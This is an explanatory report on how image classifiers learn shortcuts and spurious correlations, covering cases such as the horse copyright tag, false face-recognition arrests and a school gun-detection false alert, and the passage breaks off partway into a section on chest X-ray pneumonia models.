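# Harms from opaque image classifiers, and how concept explanations can find their causes

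## How an image classifier can be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "cow" and "camel", or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The label with the highest score is the program's prediction. Hospitals use image classifiers to screen scans, phone makers use them to sort photo albums, and ecologists use them to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers supply thousands of labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its predictions match the labels, without anyone writing a description of what a cow looks like.

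Developers can measure how often a classifier is right without knowing which properties of a picture produced its answers. Some of those properties may go along with the right answer only in the pictures the developers happened to collect, in which case the classifier passes its tests but fails in use. Researchers try to solve this problem with concept explanations, which are findings about which concepts a model relies on. A concept here is a property of pictures that people can name or recognise, such as stripes, snow or a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

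### From labelled pictures to scores

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, which record the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. It then works through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the standard form of one such step:

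$$x_j^{(l+1)} = g\left(\sum_k w_{jk}^{(l)}\, x_k^{(l)} + b_j^{(l)}\right)$$

The network computes each number in the next layer by multiplying every number in the current layer by a weight, adding up the products and an offset, and applying a fixed non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer's activations are the list of numbers it computes for one picture. In a trained network, the early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and the later ones to larger shapes and whole objects. The last layer's numbers are the scores for the labels.

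The weights usually start out random, so the first scores are no better than guesses. The training procedure compares the scores for each picture with the correct label, expresses the mismatch as a single number (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Before training, the developers set aside a random part of their pictures as a test set. The classifier's accuracy is the share of these test pictures that it gets right after training. Because the split is random, the test pictures resemble the training pictures even in ways that nobody noticed.

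A model is opaque when nobody can tell why it gives the outputs it does. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. A contract or a court order can require disclosure of a proprietary model, but disclosure does little when the model is too complicated to understand. An engineer who can see every weight of a large network has millions of numbers, but she can't read from them that the network labeled an image "cow" because of the grass. A hospital that buys a neural network from a vendor who keeps the weights private has both problems.

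### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 photographs of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. These numbers are invented, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) presents a version of this example as a thought experiment. But *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that real recognition software that recognised cows in Alpine pastures missed cows on a beach or classified them poorly.

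A classifier that labels every picture with grass "cow" and every picture with sand "camel" gets 95% right on test pictures with the same mix of animals and backgrounds. A second classifier responds to the animal and mislabels 5% of pictures on any background. It also gets 95% right, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

| Test pictures | Rule based on the ground | Rule based on the animal |
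|---|---|---|
| All, mixed as in training | 95% | 95% |
| Cows on grass | 100% | 95% |
| Cows on sand | 0% | 95% |
| Camels on sand | 100% | 95% |
| Camels on grass | 0% | 95% |
| Cows on a ranch where four in five stand on sand | 20% | 95% |

Group accuracy is accuracy measured separately on subsets of the data, like the four combinations of animal and ground here. The link between ground and label is a spurious correlation, which means that a feature and a label are linked in the data but not where the model is used. The link is very strong in the developer's collection (the correlation coefficient is 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match) but useless on the ranch. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from such a link and that works on the test data but fails elsewhere.

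Group accuracy exposes this shortcut, but it has practical limits in an audit. The exceptions are rare, so a test set of 200 pictures with the same mix holds about five cows on sand, and a single mistake moves that group's accuracy by 20 points. Accuracy on the training pictures doesn't help either, because a large network can memorise the hundred exceptions and still use the ground to classify new pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes this tendency in its survey of the field. Someone also has to think of which feature to sort the pictures by, which is easy for cows but may not be for chest X-rays.

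An image classifier can learn to identify an animal by the ground it stands on, even when the animal is in plain view, because several rules can fit the same training pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended one. When several rules fit, training tends to find the one that is easier to learn, and it also favours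 less noisy features. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise cows by the grass, which is green in nearly every picture, while a cow's outline changes with breed, posture and camera angle.

Some spurious correlations come from the world and some from the way people collect pictures. Cows stand on grass most of the time, so even a perfectly representative sample of the world's cows would contain that link. *Navigating Shortcuts* contrasts this with a photographer's signature that appears on every waterbird picture in a collection and on no landbird picture. More careful collection would remove the signature.

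Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "spurious" means. In statistics it describes a correlation in which neither thing causes the other, whether it arose by chance or through some third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 research papers and found that machine-learning researchers mostly apply other tests. They object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because acting on it would hurt someone. These tests can conflict. *Navigating Shortcuts* builds the relevance test into its formal definition, which makes grass a spurious cue for cows even if the classifier only ever sees cows on pasture, whereas under the new-data test grass becomes spurious only when the classifier is used on cows elsewhere. The account above uses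 the new-data test, mainly because an auditor can check it and because it requires her to state where the model will run. However, that test misses correlations that hold where the model is used but that no employer or hospital ought to act on.

### The tank detector

For decades, the standard warning about shortcuts was a story about the US Army. In the usual telling, researchers train a neural network to spot tanks half hidden among trees. The network correctly sorts both the training photographs and a set the researchers had held back, but it does no better than chance on new photographs. Eventually somebody notices that the tank pictures were all taken on sunny days and the pictures of empty forest on cloudy ones (or the reverse), so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

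The tank story probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the classifier relies on clouds, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Someone discovers the flaw within hours, or during a demonstration for military officers. The earliest full version in print is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which introduces the story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, repeated it in a book that year in very similar words, but without calling it a legend. A blog post, *Detecting Tanks*, considered whether the story came from a widely reused image dataset, but dropped the idea because the 1992 article rules it out.

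Two recollections go back further. Laveen Kanal worked at Philco-Ford in 1962–63 on a layered system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and by his account it performed well enough that the Army classified the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in a 2013 email that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He mentioned no test that confirmed this. The essay suggests that the talk was about Kanal's project and that, as people repeated Fredkin's suggestion, they came to describe it as a finding. That is plausible, but nobody has documented either step. A 1962 report from Kanal's group also describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so Fredkin's objection may not have applied.

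The essay does record one real case that is almost as clear. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol. They worked through one box, and so one class, at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol formed different patterns on different days, so the pattern was a clue to the class. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an analysis of which parts of the picture mattered showed that it was relying on the bubbles.

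The essay concludes that the problem is real but the legend exaggerates it, since image models usually lose some accuracy in new settings but seldom fail outright. In a 2011 comparison it cites, a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when researchers moved it from one picture collection to another. Geirhos and colleagues are more worried, and argue that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. These views can be reconciled, because a classifier can work tolerably on average while failing completely on one group of pictures, as the ground rule does with cows on sand. Averages across whole datasets are a poor way to detect such failures.

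### The husky and the wolf

Another popular example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) say openly that they made it bad on purpose, to find out whether an explanation would help people notice. People often retell the story as an accident, as does a 2017 article quoted in the tank essay. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the classifier among models that would fail in the real world, alongside ones whose faults nobody had planned.

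Researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple statistical model fitted to the activations of an early layer in a ready-made Google network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

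The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions, which were all correct except those for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced, and answered the same questions again. LIME picks out the patches of a picture that most influenced a prediction.

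Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations, and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, according to three independent judges who read the answers. These changes are large, but the sample is small, as the paper notes. No second group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking longer. The study also didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, so it's unclear whether the students became better at spotting a bad model or just more suspicious of any model. Finally, 12 students had thought of snow without the explanations, from two telling mistakes in a set of ten, and a real audit seldom starts with such a good hint.

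The same paper has better evidence that test accuracy can mislead, from a text experiment with no planted fault. The researchers used a public archive of newsgroup posts, in which headers and authors' names give away the topic. They trained one classifier on the raw posts and another on a version from which they had removed many such clues. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on the archive's own test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages the researchers had gathered separately (57.3% against 69.0%).

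### The horse and the photographer's tag

The horse finding came about by accident. PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 Flickr photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object, and researchers used it for years to compare classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used it to test a deep neural network and a model based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of statistics and takes a weighted sum of them. The two were almost level on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

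The researchers then made heat maps, overlays that mark the pixels or regions said to have influenced a prediction. The network's heat map marked the horse, while the Fisher vector model's marked the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues later reported that such tags appear on about 20% of the collection's horse pictures, and that the benchmark's makers had not noticed them. When Lapuschkin's team cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed to "horse".

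Researchers named this habit of being right for the wrong reason after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans was responding to small cues from the questioner, and failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

The classifier's average precision on horses was 80%, and only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so the tag cannot account for all of its success. Retellings tend to exaggerate the tag's effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), for example, describes a classifier that identified horses almost perfectly thanks to the tag. Many of the untagged horse pictures came from riding competitions, where the model relied on hurdles and other features of the setting. It also relied on water to recognise boats, and predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on dry land. This is the same kind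 of error as with the cow on sand, but nobody had rigged the model to make it.

The neural network relied on the horse itself and the other model relied on the tag, a detail that also gets lost. But the network had its own shortcut for aeroplanes. Before training, the researchers had padded each photograph to make it square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. The network learned to treat this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output shifted strongly when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They missed the shortcut when they inspected the heat maps by eye, and found it only with a method that groups similar heat maps together.

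### Five grades of evidence

This report sorts the cases into five grades because writers on interpretability often cite these stories alongside arrests and misdiagnoses, as if they were all evidence of the same thing.

| Grade | What it takes | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a person from a deployed system | People relied on the system in earnest, and an identifiable person suffered for it | None of those above |
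| Measured error in a deployed system | Someone tested a system in actual use and counted its mistakes, with no known victim | None of those above |
| Failure of a research model | The fault arose unplanned in a model that researchers had built for study | Horse tag, aeroplane padding, insect bubbles |
| Staged demonstration | Researchers planted the fault to see what would follow | Husky and wolf, stars and moons |
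| Legend | No primary source exists | Tank detector |

The cows and camels example does not belong in the table because a thought experiment is not evidence that anything happened. The beach photographs it is based on would count as an example of research models failing.

Public records do not always make these distinctions. The AI Incident Database lists the tank story as *Incident 29*. The entry calls the story "potentially apocryphal" but lists the United States government as both the alleged developer and the party harmed. The database's editors have tightened their criteria since they accepted the entry, and they keep a list of entries they have downgraded from incidents (AI Incident Database, 2022). They downgraded one case because it was an academic finding about a weakness. They downgraded another, a security laboratory's attack on Tesla's lane recognition, because the harms were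 only projected. The tank story is on the same list as a candidate for removal.

A grade depends on what happened and to whom, regardless of how firmly anyone has traced the failure to a particular concept. The horse tag hurt no one, but the evidence about the cause is unusually good, because researchers removed the tag and put it back, and the prediction changed each time. An arrest can get the highest grade even if nobody, including the police who relied on the match, knows which features of the photograph produced the match.

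## Wrongful arrests and false gun alerts

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least fifteen people after face recognition software misidentified them. In October 2025, officers in Maryland drew guns on a teenager because a camera system mistook an object in his hand for a gun. These cases belong in the highest grade of evidence, harm to a person from a deployed system. In most of them, though, several people could have caught the software's mistake before it hurt anyone, so it takes care to determine how much of the harm the model caused.

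### How a face search ranks people

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn a picture of a face into a template, a list of numbers much like the activations of a late layer. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. Unlike a classifier for cows and camels, the system has no fixed set of labels.

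Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, describe a police search step by step in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which they filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon. An operator submits a picture of an unknown person, the probe image. The software finds the face, computes its template and compares that template with every template in a database of mugshots or driving licences. Each comparison yields a similarity score. A common measure for two templates *a* and *b* is the cosine similarity:

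$$s(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists are the same apart from scale, and it falls as they differ more. Some systems convert it to a percentage or to a number between zero and 1,000. The software then sorts the stored faces by score and returns the highest-scoring candidates, of which there may be dozens or even hundreds.

A face search always ranks someone first, even if the culprit isn't in the database. The top result is then whichever innocent person the software scores as most similar to the culprit. An agency can set a threshold and ignore every score below it, but this protects people less as the database grows. Florida's FACES system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in a million comparisons between different people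 passes the threshold. A search of 38.5 million images would still return 38 or 39 wrong faces on average. At one in 100 million, about a third of searches would return at least one wrong face, if the comparisons are independent.

A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance depends on facts the score doesn't reflect, above all whether the culprit is in the database. The officer also can't check what the score is based on. Each algorithm learns its own way of comparing faces, and the ACLU's lawyers point out that this makes it hard to determine what the system is measuring.

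Police often test a candidate from the software's search by putting his photograph in a line-up. The software chose him because he looks like the culprit, and police choose the other photographs to resemble him, so he will usually be the closest match to the culprit in the set. An honest witness with an imperfect memory will tend to pick him. The line-up looks like independent confirmation but largely repeats the search. According to the ACLU's complaint, police showed a witness such a line-up in more than half of the known wrongful arrests.

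### How many arrests are known

According to the complaint, dated July 2026, fifteen wrongful arrests were publicly known. A few months earlier, the ACLU had counted Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail on Maryland charges, as the fourteenth. At least one more case has come out since. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, whom Payne calls Nick, whose arrest by Jacksonville officers cost him $45,000. The complaint's list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit led to an important ruling in November 2026. The total is therefore now at least sixteen, and probably seventeen.

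The true number may be much higher. Police arrested Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026, and the ACLU accuses the police of hiding the face search from the court that issued the warrant. A defendant who never learns of the search can't report it. We also can't calculate an error rate from the count, because nobody keeps a national record of how many searches police run or how many lead to the right person.

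### Robert Dillon

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gives Dillon's first name as Richard and the year of his arrest as 2023, but the court papers give his name as Robert and the date as 26 August 2024. Those papers present one side of an unresolved lawsuit. Some of their claims quote police records and are fairly solid. Others are made "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their client believes but can't yet prove.

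Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer took two photographs with his phone, apparently of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for a facial match using these photographs or others no better. The sergeant emailed the investigating officer on 15 December. The investigating officer wrote in his notes that the search had revealed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who caught crabs for a living in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

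The model gave the wrong man a high score. It is difficult to say more about the error because, the lawyers believe, the sergeant did not pass on the number of candidates or their scores. A high score for a stranger may not be unusual when the picture is poor and the database is large.

The officer had several reasons to doubt the match, according to the ACLU's complaint. The restaurant's manager had told him the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon told him by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Automatic licence plate readers had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. The officer left all of this out of his warrant application. The suspect also seems to have ordered through an app or online, which would have left an account or payment record, but the lawyers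 believe nobody asked McDonald's for it.

The officer arranged a line-up with Dillon's photograph and five others. The manager, who had been busy with her work during the incident, picked Dillon and wrote that she was certain. The police never showed the girl any photographs. In the warrant application, the officer wrote that the manager had picked the same man the sergeant had identified with face recognition, so a judge could easily have taken her choice for a second source of evidence.

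A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Dillon spent a night in custody and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest according to the dates in the complaint, although its text gives 69. Jacksonville Beach's police had a written policy that face searches produce only leads. The policy required officers to determine identity themselves but did not define what would count as doing so, and the investigating officer may well have thought that the line-up was enough. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas sheriff's office stated more firmly that face recognition results "are never 'matches'".

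### Angela Lipps and other distant suspects

In July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. The ACLU's complaint lists her among people arrested after police relied on a false match. Press accounts disagree on how long she spent in jail. The public record supports the basic sequence of a wrong match followed by an arrest in another state, but it gives little basis for judging how the software produced the match.

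In her case, as in several others, the suspect lived far from the crime. Randal Reid had never been to Louisiana when Georgia police arrested him on a Louisiana warrant. Jalil Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, and spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false match in a car theft case. Detectives traditionally start with people connected to the place or the victim. A face search ignores such connections, and the more people its database covers, the more likely it is that the closest lookalike lives far away. Investigators should therefore look for evidence that a suspect who lives far away made the trip, though distance alone doesn't prove innocence, since people do travel to commit fraud.

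### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The fullest account of the search that followed is a newsletter article, *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), which is weaker evidence than a court document. By that account, a detective ran an image from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. At least one result had to be wrong. The detective settled on Osorio for reasons not given in the lawsuit. The newsletter also relays the lawsuit's description of two men with little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair.

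Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits. He saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

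The ruling has limits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Other courts don't have to follow a single district judge. Meredith also didn't need to decide how accurate the software was or what it had responded to, because he objected to the missing corroboration. Osorio's complaint describes a Florence police policy that already limited face matches to investigative leads. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a template with a similar rule, that a face match alone does not establish probable cause. Florence and Jacksonville Beach both seem to have had sensible rules that failed to stop an arrest. The risk of personal liability may change officers' behaviour more than the rules did.

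### Error gaps between groups

Individual arrests can't show whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. To find out, researchers need to measure its accuracy on many faces from each group.

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), the study that made the subject famous, tested three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin tone. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies have since replaced those programs, so the figures are out of date. The figures also don't apply to police face searches, because a program can mislabel a woman's sex and still match two pictures of her correctly.

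Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019). They measured false negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of one person, and false positives, where it matches pictures of two different people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. False positive rates were generally higher for women than for men. They were also high for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and low for Eastern Europeans, but many algorithms from China had low rates for East Asians. This exception suggests that the training pictures matter, although NIST didn't test causes.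 Error rates also varied widely between algorithms, so an auditor needs results for the particular product and version that a police force uses.

British tests provide the second grade of evidence, test results for a system in actual use. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind face searches of the UK's Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory counted how often a search for somebody who wasn't in the database returned a candidate. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The combined figure for Black people hides a large difference between women, at 9.9%, and men, at 0.4%.

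A higher threshold narrows such gaps but also removes correct leads. The Guardian reported the same month that British police leaders had raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision a month later when forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm.

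Aman Bhatta and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, studied why two face matchers made more mistakes about women than about men. Beards and moustaches make men look less alike, which helps a matcher tell them apart. Men's and women's hairstyles also cover the face to different degrees. When the researchers compared men and women whose hair covered the face in a similar way, most of the gap disappeared for both white and African American faces. Hair might also explain part of the British gap between Black women and Black men, but the study used other software and didn't try to explain differences between races.

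In *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tested programs that label a face as male or female, using artificial faces that differed in one attribute at a time, such as skin colour or hair length. A conventional comparison of real photographs pointed to gender and skin colour as sources of error, while the controlled comparison pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. In collections of real photographs, skin colour is correlated with other features, so an auditor who compares groups can draw a false conclusion from the correlation, much as a classifier does. Artificial faces can also mislead an auditor, because a generator that changes skin colour may subtly change something else.

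Knowing that hair matters would help a developer collect better pictures or a police force refuse unsuitable ones. But it doesn't make the gap less harmful, since a woman arrested because of a false match gains nothing from learning that her hairstyle caused it. These studies also don't explain any particular arrest. The footage in Dillon's case showed a white man, and nobody has published a test of which features of the photograph led the software to pick Dillon.

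### Seventeen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools use software from the company Omnilert to search security camera images for guns. District safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of Doritos and put it in his pocket a few minutes before the police came. The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman.

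| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It is after hours, so the officer calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

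The model sent a false alert at 7:04 and had no further part in the incident. The safeguard worked at first, because reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal reported the cancelled alert to an officer instead of calling the safety office. By the time the report reached patrol officers, it described a person with a weapon rather than a possible gun in a camera image. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department that sent the officers, so the department had the correct information seventeen minutes before the officers arrived.

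Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. The investigators thought that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text announcing a cancellation. The principal noticed it only after speaking with police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The district described in-person training for administrators before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, and the investigators couldn't confirm that the training took place. They recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that the district train people twice a year.

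Shortly after the incident, Julian Jones, the councilman and a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes have "multiple failure points". Judging by the timeline, he was right, and the software deserves a fairly small share of the blame for what happened after 7:06. School officials went further and said Omnilert had worked as intended. But by that standard, no false alert would count as a failure as long as somebody had a chance to cancel it.

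### The bag or the hand

The company and the inspector general gave different explanations for the software's alert. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the Doritos bag, together with other problems in the image, made the bag look like a gun. Allen disagreed when the police showed him the picture. The inspector general concluded that the perceived threat came from "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and not from the bag, according to the report as quoted in The Baltimore Banner. Allen was holding an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, reported the same finding.

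The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If glare on foil caused the alert, the company could add pictures of shiny packaging to its training data or adjust the cameras. If the hand caused it, any student with a phone at his hip is at some risk. Both may also have contributed, with the glare obscuring the object and the pose making it look like a gun.

As reported in the press, neither explanation is based on a test of the model. Both seem to come from people looking at the image and judging what in it resembles a gun. Those judgments show what could fool a person, but the software may have responded to something else, such as the edge of the bench or the contrast between a sleeve and the wall. The evidence about the horse tag was much better because Lapuschkin and colleagues altered the pictures. Omnilert could run the same kind of test on the stored frame by painting out the object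 while keeping the hand, then changing the lighting while keeping both the object and the hand, and recording the score each time. This would establish only what caused the alert, not whether the test could have prevented the harm.

The inspector general's finding on race has a similar weakness. Allen is Black, and some people had complained that the software targeted students of colour. The investigators found that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that it considers only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. But a system can make more mistakes about one group without receiving race as an input. Face matchers also work from the picture alone, and the British tests found a gap of more than a hundredfold between groups. To find out whether Omnilert is biased, the district would have to count false alerts by group and compare them with how often each group appears on camera.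 Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which can't be determined by examining the software.

Allen and his three friends sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint, whose claims no court has yet tested. They allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and that the police made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert." The defendants include the school system, the police department, the principal and the company. The case could produce better evidence about the alert, because the plaintiffs can ask the court to order the company to hand over its records.

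### Other alerts from camera systems

Many other false alerts did not have the consequences that the one at Kenwood did. The district has received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general's report. Some of the rest may have been correct detections, because a real gun carried by a police officer would also require no call. Still, the figure suggests that reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless images, which makes it harder to stay alert for the rare real threat. It also doesn't measure how many guns the system misses.

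Human reviewers can also miss a false alert. In December 2025 a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes, a competing camera system, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes has its own staff check images before it warns a school, and they approved this one. The student was wearing a military-style costume for a themed dress-up day and was reportedly holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The pose and costume may have misled both the software and the reviewers.

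The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found that four of the state's 24 school districts used AI to analyse camera images and that six were considering it. The centre warned that no weapon detector in its study was fully accurate, so a person has to verify every alert. At Kenwood, three people checked the alert and reached the right conclusion, but the procedure did not require the principal or the police to wait for it.

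## Medical image models that read the wrong signs

Nobody has shown which image features produced the false face matches or the gun alert at Kenwood. In medical imaging, by contrast, researchers have traced the errors of several models to particular features, such as a chest drain or a line of ink, but there are hardly any documented cases of patients harmed as a result. Most of these were research models that no doctor used to treat anyone. The main exception is a skin-cancer network approved in Europe as a medical device, but the evidence about it comes from a study, not from routine care.

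Medical studies seldom rely on plain accuracy, because it misleads when a disease is rare. If 3% of patients have a fracture, a program that always answers "no fracture" is 97% accurate. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it:

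$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's written reports also labeled cases positive more readily.

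The researchers trained one network on each of the two large collections and one on both together. These are the AUCs:

| Training pictures | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

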